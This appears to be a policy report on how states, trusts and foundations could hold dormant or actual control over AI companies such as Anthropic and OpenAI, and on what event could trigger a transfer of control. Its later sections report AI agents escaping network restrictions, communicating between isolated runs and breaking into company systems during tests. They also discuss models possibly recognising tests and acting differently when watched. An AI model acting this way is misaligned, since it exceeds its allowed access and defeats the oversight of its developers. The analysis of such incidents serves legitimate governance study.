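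Other counts differ because they measure different things. *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker (Hillman, 2026), listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by 30 July, including deals by the International Development Finance Corporation, a federal investment bank. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* leaves most of that bank's deals out because Congress expressly authorized it to buy minority stakes. The dashboard counts companies rather than deals and includes pending agreements. It also includes contingent rights, such as warrants, and control rights with no economic value, so it would presumably count a dormant state share.

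Fortune found in July that the government publishes no consolidated list of its stakes. For ordinary stakes this is mainly an accounting problem. It is more serious for contingent rights, because investors and employees could not know which companies the state might one day control or what would trigger that control.

Federal stakes in mining companies take several forms. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm's guide to these stakes, lists ordinary shares, loans that convert into shares, warrants, and convertible preferred shares. The Pentagon's preferred shares in MP Materials, a rare earths producer, come with consent rights over some of the company's decisions. In September 2026 the Pentagon also agreed to put $450 million into Elmet, a tungsten producer, through preferred shares that the company can redeem. The Pentagon's stake will be almost 20%, according to Miningmx's *Pentagon takes stake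 in US tungsten miner* (2026). Smitson's post said the stake "looks like a golden share".

The legal basis for some of these deals is disputed. Mueller (2026), in *‘This pushes the boundaries’*, reported that the White House helped the Pentagon prepare a legal opinion to justify its stakes in more than half a dozen companies. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, argues that the Pentagon's likely justifications fail. If a court agreed with Press, a company might be able to escape the state's rights when the state wanted to use them.

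### Proposals for stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, Trump talked about the government taking stakes in AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). Several more detailed proposals appeared around the same time. In *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Wu (2026) compares ways for the government to own part of an AI company and asks which redistribute the gains from AI and which strengthen public oversight. Most of the proposals concentrate on redistribution, which is a different aim from oversight.

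Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the **American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act** in June 2026. It would take a 50% stake, with voting rights, in every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from developers to chipmakers, and use the returns to pay every American annually. *The Shareholder's Brake*, by scenarica, describes the stake as a one-time transfer of stock from companies with revenue above $200 million.

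A revenue threshold is a kind of trigger, because a small company would owe nothing until it grew. But the threshold depends on a company's size rather than the danger it poses. A company selling a harmless product could cross it, while a laboratory with little revenue could build something dangerous and stay below it. Once the government had its shares, no later event would change its powers.

Owning half of the shares would also not guarantee the state half of the votes. In the earlier example, a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founder's shares with ten votes each. If it issued 100 new ordinary shares to the state, the state would own half the shares but have only 100 of the 290 votes (34%), the same number as the founder.

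A related plan by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, described on TaxProf Blog (2026), would deal with this problem by having the company issue shares to the government "in exact proportion to the share classes already outstanding". In the example, the state would receive 90 ordinary and 10 founder's shares, giving it 190 of 380 votes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see it as an advantage that the company would need no new type of security, which a dormant state share would be by definition. The rule of proportion would also be awkward to apply where one class consists of a single share with special powers.

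With exactly half the votes, the state could block any decision that needed a majority, but could not pass one alone. With the support of even a small shareholder, it could elect the whole board. The state would have far more control than China has through its 1% stakes, and would have it immediately.

A few weeks after Sanders introduced the bill, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met officials and proposed giving the government a stake, reportedly 5%. As reported, this was an ordinary stake that did not depend on any later event. A 5% holder has little influence over a board that others elect, so the main effect would be financial. The stake would also give the government a reason to want OpenAI to succeed.

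**Passive funds.** OpenAI suggested a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy document, according to the American Action Forum. The think tank compares the idea with the Sanders bill and the administration's own deals. A passive fund would hold shares for the public's benefit and leave decisions to the companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite public investors as precedents, including Norway's sovereign wealth fund and CalPERS, which invests the pensions of California's public employees.

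Such a fund might receive no dividends for years. Fortune cites internal OpenAI documents that projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. The fund could still gain from a rising share price, as the US government did when the value of its Intel stake rose to almost five times what it had paid.

Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) opposes using shareholdings to steer companies. It argues that Norway's large holdings in oil companies did not make those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on them made it less willing to act on the climate. American public pension funds have also had difficulty steering companies, because their duty to earn returns overrides other aims. The essay favors sharing the gains through taxes and treating control of the companies as a separate matter.

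This is a good objection to a large economic stake. Suppose halting a dangerous project would reduce a company's value by $100 billion. A government that owned half the company would lose $50 billion by ordering the halt, and one that owned 5% would lose $5 billion. A government with a control-only share would lose nothing on its shareholding. It might still hesitate, since it would collect less tax and might depend on the company's products, but its citizens would not be expecting an annual payment. This is a reason to separate control from profit, as a dormant state share would.

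**Bostrom's share classes.** In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes that people and governments around the world should be able to buy shares in companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In one version, all shares have a claim on profits, but class A shares have one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000 (the numbers are illustrative). Anyone could buy class A shares, while class B and C shares might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

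If investors held 900,000 class A shares with one vote each, a holder of 1,000 class C shares with 1,000 votes each would have 1 million of the 1.9 million votes, a majority, with about 0.1% of the shares. A state could hold a similar class of shares, with its votes suspended until a trigger occurred.

Bostrom does not propose this, and much of the model conflicts with it. The host government would promise not to nationalize the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. Foreign investors need these promises to have a stake in the project rather than a reason to race against it. The host could still use its ordinary regulatory powers, even to halt the development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards. On this view, the state can stop a dangerous project through regulation, so a right to take over the company would only frighten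 investors.

Whether a dormant share would break the host's promise probably depends on its terms. Investors could price a narrow right that lasted six months and didn't affect their profits, but they would have more reason to fear a vague trigger controlled by one country's president. Bostrom also points out that the United States has only about 4.2% of the world's population, so a national project would leave most people without a say in it. A share held by the US government alone would have the same problem.

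The proposals compare as follows under the five terms.

| Term | Sanders bill | OpenAI's offer | Passive fund | Bostrom's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | A federal fund | The US government | A public fund | Private investors and governments worldwide |
| Trigger | The company reaches a certain size | None reported | None | None for the shares |
| Determiner | Whoever applies the size test | None needed | None needed | None needed |
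| Powers gained | Half the shares, with votes | About 5% of the shares | A share of the returns | Votes that depend on the class of share |
| Price and duration | No payment; no known end date | Reportedly a gift; no end date reported | Depends on the design | The market price; until the holder sells |

None of them would give a state control of an AI company after a dangerous event. The closest idea is a suggestion Bostrom makes in passing, which concerns hardware rather than shares. Several parties could each hold a key to a mechanism for remotely disabling critical AI chips, which would work only if enough of them agreed and certain conditions were met. Bostrom mentions it as a possible last resort for other governments if the United States broke its promises. No single government could use the mechanism alone. It could stop the company's computers, but it would not let anyone replace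 the board or decide what the company should do next.

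## Trust-held control at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two frontier AI developers already have a mission guardian, a person or body outside the investors' control that can put the company's stated mission above profit. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints every director. Anthropic's trust exercises its power through a control-only share, which resembles a dormant state share more closely than anything a government holds in an AI company.

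### A trust without beneficiaries

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped to design the trust. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Unlike an ordinary trust, it has no beneficiaries for whom the trustees look after property and who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties.

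Someone has to be able to take the trustees to court, and Anthropic's trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its shares for long enough. It does not give the right to the public or to any public official.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic argued in 2023 that this duty was not enough, because only shareholders could elect, remove or sue the directors. The trust was meant to make a majority of directors answerable to people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic expected the trust to intervene in "extreme events" rather than ordinary commercial decisions, and gave the example of making sure that executives checked future models for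 catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first.

The idea dates from Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. In 2023 the company replaced this plan with the trust and issued it a new class of share, Class T. The trust could elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Each step depended on time or on how much money Anthropic raised, but the trust was to have a majority within four years in any event.

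Anthropic said the delay would give it time to correct mistakes in an experimental design, and that outside checks would matter more as the company's effects on society grew. Money raised is a rough measure of those effects, since training more capable models costs more. But investors may fund a company years before it becomes powerful, because they expect it to, and a cheaper training method could let a company become powerful before it raises much money.

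Anthropic's trustees can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, a right the US government lacks at Intel. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trustees have since chosen their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to a committee of the board. They must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

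The original trustees included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on how to make AI systems act as intended, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. By October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, remained from that group, and one seat was empty. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

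The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That may be too harsh, since a central banker knows a lot about emergencies. But a group that picks its own successors can gradually change character without outsiders having a vote.

### How the trust reached a majority

According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority in April, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Jay Kreps. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's 14 April post announcing the appointment.

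The majority lasted only a few weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him by 7 October (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For about five months, the trust was entitled to a majority but did not have one, simply because it had not filled a seat. Governments also leave posts vacant, and a state share whose main power was to appoint directors would be of little use in an emergency if the state had no candidates ready.

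Accounts of the trust's other powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The 2023 documents mention only a right to advance notice of certain actions. These accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects. According to loops, the actions that require notice include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice would give the trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them.

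Popular AI, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust could not itself order Anthropic to stop training a model. It would have to elect directors who wanted to stop and judged that stopping was consistent with their legal duties to the company.

### The five classes of share

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. On 18 November it set the price at $83 a share and said it expected trading to start the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The sale closed on 20 November, and investors bought 1.127 billion shares, according to the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 a share, they paid about $93.5 billion.

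The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), divides the company's stock into five classes. Three of them are control-only shares.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on "certain limited matters" |
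| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the three board seats that the trust does not fill. If the founders agree with one another, they can win any such vote by themselves, so they and the trust choose the whole board without public investors' votes.

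Founder control is common in technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's version separates votes from profits to an unusual degree. Its seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together they own about twice as many shares as Anthropic's charitable fund, whose 846.8 million Class N shares are about 5% of the company, so the founders own roughly 10%. If they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

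Two conditional rules limit the founders' power. Under the first, if a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Suppose three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, while Class A holders vote 60% in favour and 40% against. The Class F votes also split 60–40, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the Class A shareholders, who include the founders themselves.

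The second rule ends the founders' special vote altogether. The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds it. Ordinary shareholders would then elect directors to the three board seats that the founders now fill, and the trust would keep its majority.

That event would also split the board into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win two annual elections to replace most of the directors. If a dormant state share carried only votes at annual meetings, the state could likewise need more than a year to gain control of such a board, so the share would also need to carry the power to remove directors immediately.

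Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the Class T share. KSL reports that if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired it, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. A government that took the share could choose most of the directors, but those directors would still have to balance profit, the public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

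### Who can end the trust

The Class T share has no expiry date, so the trust's permanence depends on who can amend its terms. In 2023 there were three ways to do this, which Morley and colleagues describe:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree to one, but only until the trustees gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

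The limit on the second method makes sense because, once the trustees could choose most of the directors, an agreement between trustees and directors would have been close to the trustees agreeing with themselves. The third method was a "failsafe" for investors in case the trustees behaved badly. The required majority was to rise over time, as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and its technology became more powerful.

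The current rules are harder to establish. The charter in force before the public offering had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, according to loops. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which neither Anthropic nor the trust had published by early October.

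Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, but does not give the majorities required. The Class E shares have no claim on profits and no vote on general matters, and Popular AI describes their purpose as voting on "specified protections". They are probably how the staff give the consent that the founders need before they can weaken the trust.

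In 2023 the failsafe protected investors from the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, it now serves different people, because outside investors have had less than half of the general vote since the offering and could not reach a supermajority of it without the founders. If changing the trust required 75% of the general vote, for example, the founders would need about half the Class A votes, while Class A holders could not change it alone even if they all agreed. The founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. Employees would then be an important check on management, but the most famous dispute over a mission guardian does not suggest that they will take the guardian's side.

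### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit fully controlled its commercial business. On 17 November, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors had no duty to maximize investors' returns. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

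Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy some of their shares at a price valuing OpenAI at $86 billion. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal left.

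A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required dismissal. It attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous project. It did show that the legal right to dismiss an executive gives a board little power if the staff can leave together and a rich competitor will employ them. The directors also explained their decision badly, which made it easy for employees to assume the worst. A board with published evidence of a serious accident might have kept more of them.

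Anthropic's trust could face pressure from business partners too. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, in shares that carry no general vote, Zinner reports. Contracts with suppliers also determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. If the trust's directors halted a major product, revenue would fall but those payments would still be due.

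However, the company would have some time. Zinner estimates that it would keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private sale, more than the bills for that year. There is also no evidence that any supplier has used its contract to influence Anthropic's decisions. In the short run, the trust's weak point is more likely to be the staff, as it was for OpenAI's board.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case for an exit

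In a legal analysis, Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that a supermajority of investors should be able to end a mission-guardian arrangement. They discuss the OpenAI crisis and the older case of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. The sale agreement created an independent board to protect the brand and its social mission, and let that board choose most of its own members. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The agreement gave the board and Unilever separate responsibilities, but a decision about where to sell ice cream could fall within the responsibilities of either.

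In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, who continued the sales. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued. A judge refused to block the deal while the case continued, and the parties settled that December. The board sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of suppressing its statements about the war in Gaza. Unilever could not simply dismiss the board, but that protection did not let the board dictate how Unilever ran the business.

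OpenAI's guardian had almost complete legal power and lost it in days. The guardian at Ben & Jerry's kept its limited power for decades, but the owner found a way around its most contentious decision. In both cases, the parties had no agreed procedure for ending the guardian's role when the relationship failed.

Letting investors vote to remove the guardian would provide a check on its trustees. Self-appointed trustees can misread the mission, pursue a different one or become incompetent, and without such a vote, no election can remove them. Investors who know they can never escape the guardian's control will pay less for shares, which makes it more expensive for founders to create a guardian. A vote also has advantages over a revolt like the one at OpenAI, because it has a known threshold, takes time and lets both sides make their case. A high threshold would prevent a single large investor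 from removing the guardian over an ordinary disagreement.

The objection to trust-held control is that the trustees would be weakest when they were most needed. Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitored AI companies' safety commitments, raised a version of it in a 2024 LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not disclosed how large a shareholder majority could overrule the trustees, so outsiders could not tell whether a few big investors could do it.

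Even a very high voting threshold for removing trustees might not protect them. Suppose that halting a model would cost investors $100 billion and spare everyone else an expected $300 billion of harm. The halt would be worthwhile, but every investor who cares only about returns would vote to remove the trustees who ordered it. A supermajority rule protects trustees when investors disagree with one another, but does little when a costly safety measure hurts them all. Trustees who expected to be overruled might also avoid ordering the halt.

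Investors have a stronger case for overriding trustees who are wrong for years than trustees who make a single urgent decision. If a vote to end the trust took effect only after 12 months, trustees could still stop a dangerous release, and investors could eventually remove trustees who were harming the company for no good reason. This would not satisfy investors who feared that competitors would overtake them during a year-long halt. The founders' majority at Anthropic complicates this further, because a vote there no longer depends mainly on investors who want returns.

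### The OpenAI Foundation and two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the company, the exclusive right to appoint its directors, and the power to remove them at any time. It also received a warrant for more shares if the share price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Unlike Anthropic's trust, the foundation profits when the company does, which gives it money for its charitable work but also more to lose from halting a product.

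The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had a say in all this because the nonprofit is a charity. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, and one of the job's traditional duties is to make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes. Both officials examined the plan and agreed not to oppose it in exchange for commitments. Delaware recorded its terms in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding. The main commitments were these:

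- The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint directors of the company.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the foundation can require changes, and can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings.
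- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not be directors of the company.
- The company must tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

When OpenAI reorganized, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. The fifth commitment improved on this by providing for two foundation directors who do not sit on the company's board, but they are still a minority.

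The attorneys general have three kinds of power. They can obtain information through the promised notice and their general authority to investigate charities. They can object to a proposed change, which gives them some bargaining power when the company needs their cooperation, as the British government had with the buyer of Royal Mail. And they can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose or breaks its commitments. A judge could then order the foundation to comply or, in a serious case, remove its directors.

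The attorneys general cannot appoint a director of OpenAI, vote any shares or order the company to withdraw a model. The safety committee can stop a release, but it belongs to the foundation and takes no instructions from a state. If the committee approved a model that an attorney general considered dangerous, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that the foundation had broken a legal duty, which is much harder to prove than a mistake. A judge can issue a temporary order quickly, but a full case could take years.

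This is still the nearest thing to a public check on who controls a frontier AI developer. It exists because OpenAI, unlike most companies, began as a charity. According to Morley and colleagues, no public official has a comparable role in enforcing Anthropic's trust.

| Term | Anthropic's trust | Anthropic's founders | OpenAI Foundation | Attorneys general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Trustees who choose their successors | A company owned by the seven co-founders | A nonprofit | Officials of Delaware and California |
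| Trigger | Time or money raised, for each extra board seat; now complete | None to begin; deadlock or departures limit or end it | None | A suspected breach of charitable duties or commitments |
| Determiner | Dates and fundraising totals | The founders' votes and a count of those remaining | None needed | A court |
| Powers | Elect and remove four of seven directors | 50.1% of the general vote | Appoint and remove every director | Investigate, object and sue |
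| Price and duration | No expiry, but open to amendment | Lapses 90 days after fewer than three remain | No end date | Part of the office; no end date |

The passage of time, fundraising totals and founders' departures are hard to dispute, but none of them measures danger. Anthropic's trust would have gained its majority on schedule even if the company's models had been harmless, and an accident in 2024 would not have brought the date forward. One of the trust's rights does take a model's capability into account, but it only entitles the trustees to a warning before Anthropic transfers the model to someone else. OpenAI and Microsoft tied contractual rights to the arrival of AGI, but those rights concerned technology and revenue, not board seats. No government holds Anthropic's Class T or Class F share, or the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors.

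## What event could trigger a transfer of control over an AI company

The trigger for a dormant state share would need to depend on danger, unlike the dates and fundraising totals that gave Anthropic's trust its board seats. Someone outside the company would also need to be able to verify that the trigger had been met. The main candidates are a measured capability of the company's models, a serious incident, a breach of a safety commitment, and an official declaration that the company's work has become too dangerous.

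| Trigger | Can outsiders observe it? | Can the company delay or hide it? | Does it come early enough? | Who determines it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Only with access to internal models and data | Yes, through its choice of tests and of what to publish | Possibly, before any harm | Today, the company |
| Serious incident | If it harms outsiders; otherwise rarely | Yes, often for months | Only if a small incident precedes a large one | The company at first, then a regulator or court |
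| Breach of a commitment | The promise is usually public, but compliance is not | Yes, and it may be able to rewrite the promise | Often | An auditor or court |
| Official declaration | Yes | Only by keeping officials uninformed | As soon as officials are willing to act | The official |

### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The main real-world contract that tied rights to an AI capability was between OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. The contract, made public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*.

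A judge would have struggled with that definition, because "most" work could mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. A system that did all office work but no physical work might pass on one measure and fail on another. In 2023 the companies reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion (press reports cited in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This was more precise, but it still required a forecast of what the systems could earn. Like the revenue threshold in the Sanders bill, it also measured commercial success rather than danger.

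Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare this too early, according to Fortune (2025). The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, and they made fewer rights depend on one (Microsoft, 2025). Six months later, they tied the main remaining rights to fixed dates instead (Microsoft, 2026).

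| Right | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI, or through 2030 if that came first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

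Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. OpenAI had never declared AGI under it, so nobody knows how the panel would have worked.

The panel was designed to prevent a false declaration of AGI. It would have met only after OpenAI declared AGI, and this arrangement suited Microsoft because OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration. Under a dormant state share, the company would stand to lose from declaring AGI, so a panel that waited for it to do so might never meet. The panel would need the power to open an inquiry and inspect models on its own initiative.

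The companies said they made the 2026 changes for simplicity and predictability. They chose dates over a capability trigger even though they had good lawyers, close knowledge of the technology and a lot of money at stake. A government could not do the same, because a date would give it control whether or not anything dangerous had happened.

### A measured capability

Anthropic has a more precise threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models improve. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make capabilities improve faster than people can check them. The July 2026 version sets two conditions, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much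 to the research. Second, the increase must be plausibly due to AI doing research, and not to other causes such as more computing power.

Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

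METR staff then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the results:

- On Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.
- When METR included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4.
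- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. In its share prospectus, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If control of the company had depended on this number, a court would have had to choose between statistical methods, and its choice could have decided who appointed the board.

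Outsiders could not check the conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but whoever decides whether a dormant share takes effect would need the right to see such evidence and to show it to a judge in private.

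The threshold may also come late, after research inside the company has already changed dramatically. Cotra reasons that AI progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If computing power grows at its usual rate and overall progress still doubles, methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as usual. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so faster work does not speed up discovery by the same amount. If labour and experiments matter equally, effective labour has to increase by the square of the increase in discovery, or roughly four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which raises her estimate to about ten times. These figures depend on a simple model, and Cotra calls them very uncertain.

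Annual tests would make the delay worse. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. A model could pass a test in January and be far more capable by December.

Developers' tests have other weaknesses. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, points out that the company's best task-based tests of research ability no longer distinguish between models, because models score so highly on them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and a model might behave differently when it knows it is being tested. The company had also updated its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Updates may be sensible as knowledge improves, but a company should not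 be able to change a threshold that would trigger a transfer of control over it.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers did not intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but made no redactions.

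If METR is right, a state that relied on the company's own assessments could hold a share that never became active even as the risk rose. An unmet trigger would then be weak evidence of safety.

### A serious incident

An accident is easier to explain to a judge than a score on a capability index, but even the company may not recognize one at first. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, got around network restrictions during internal training and cybersecurity tests. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, report that engineers saw some of the unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

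After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. If each case had counted towards a transfer of control, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to search. A well-designed trigger would therefore treat an incident the company concealed much more severely than one it reported promptly.

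California and New York have passed laws that require developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), companies must report an incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation.

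The shorter deadline might have made little difference at OpenAI, because the company took about two months to understand what its engineers had seen and could hardly have reported the incident before then. Lawyers could also argue at length over whether California's definition covers a break-in that began during a cybersecurity test and injured nobody. The definition covers catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and theft of a model that leads to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

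In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) expects similar trouble with any federal definition. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the definition of a reportable incident was still not settled. A vague definition causes some unnecessary paperwork when companies only have to report, but in a transfer of control it could cause years of litigation over whether the state's directors had any authority.

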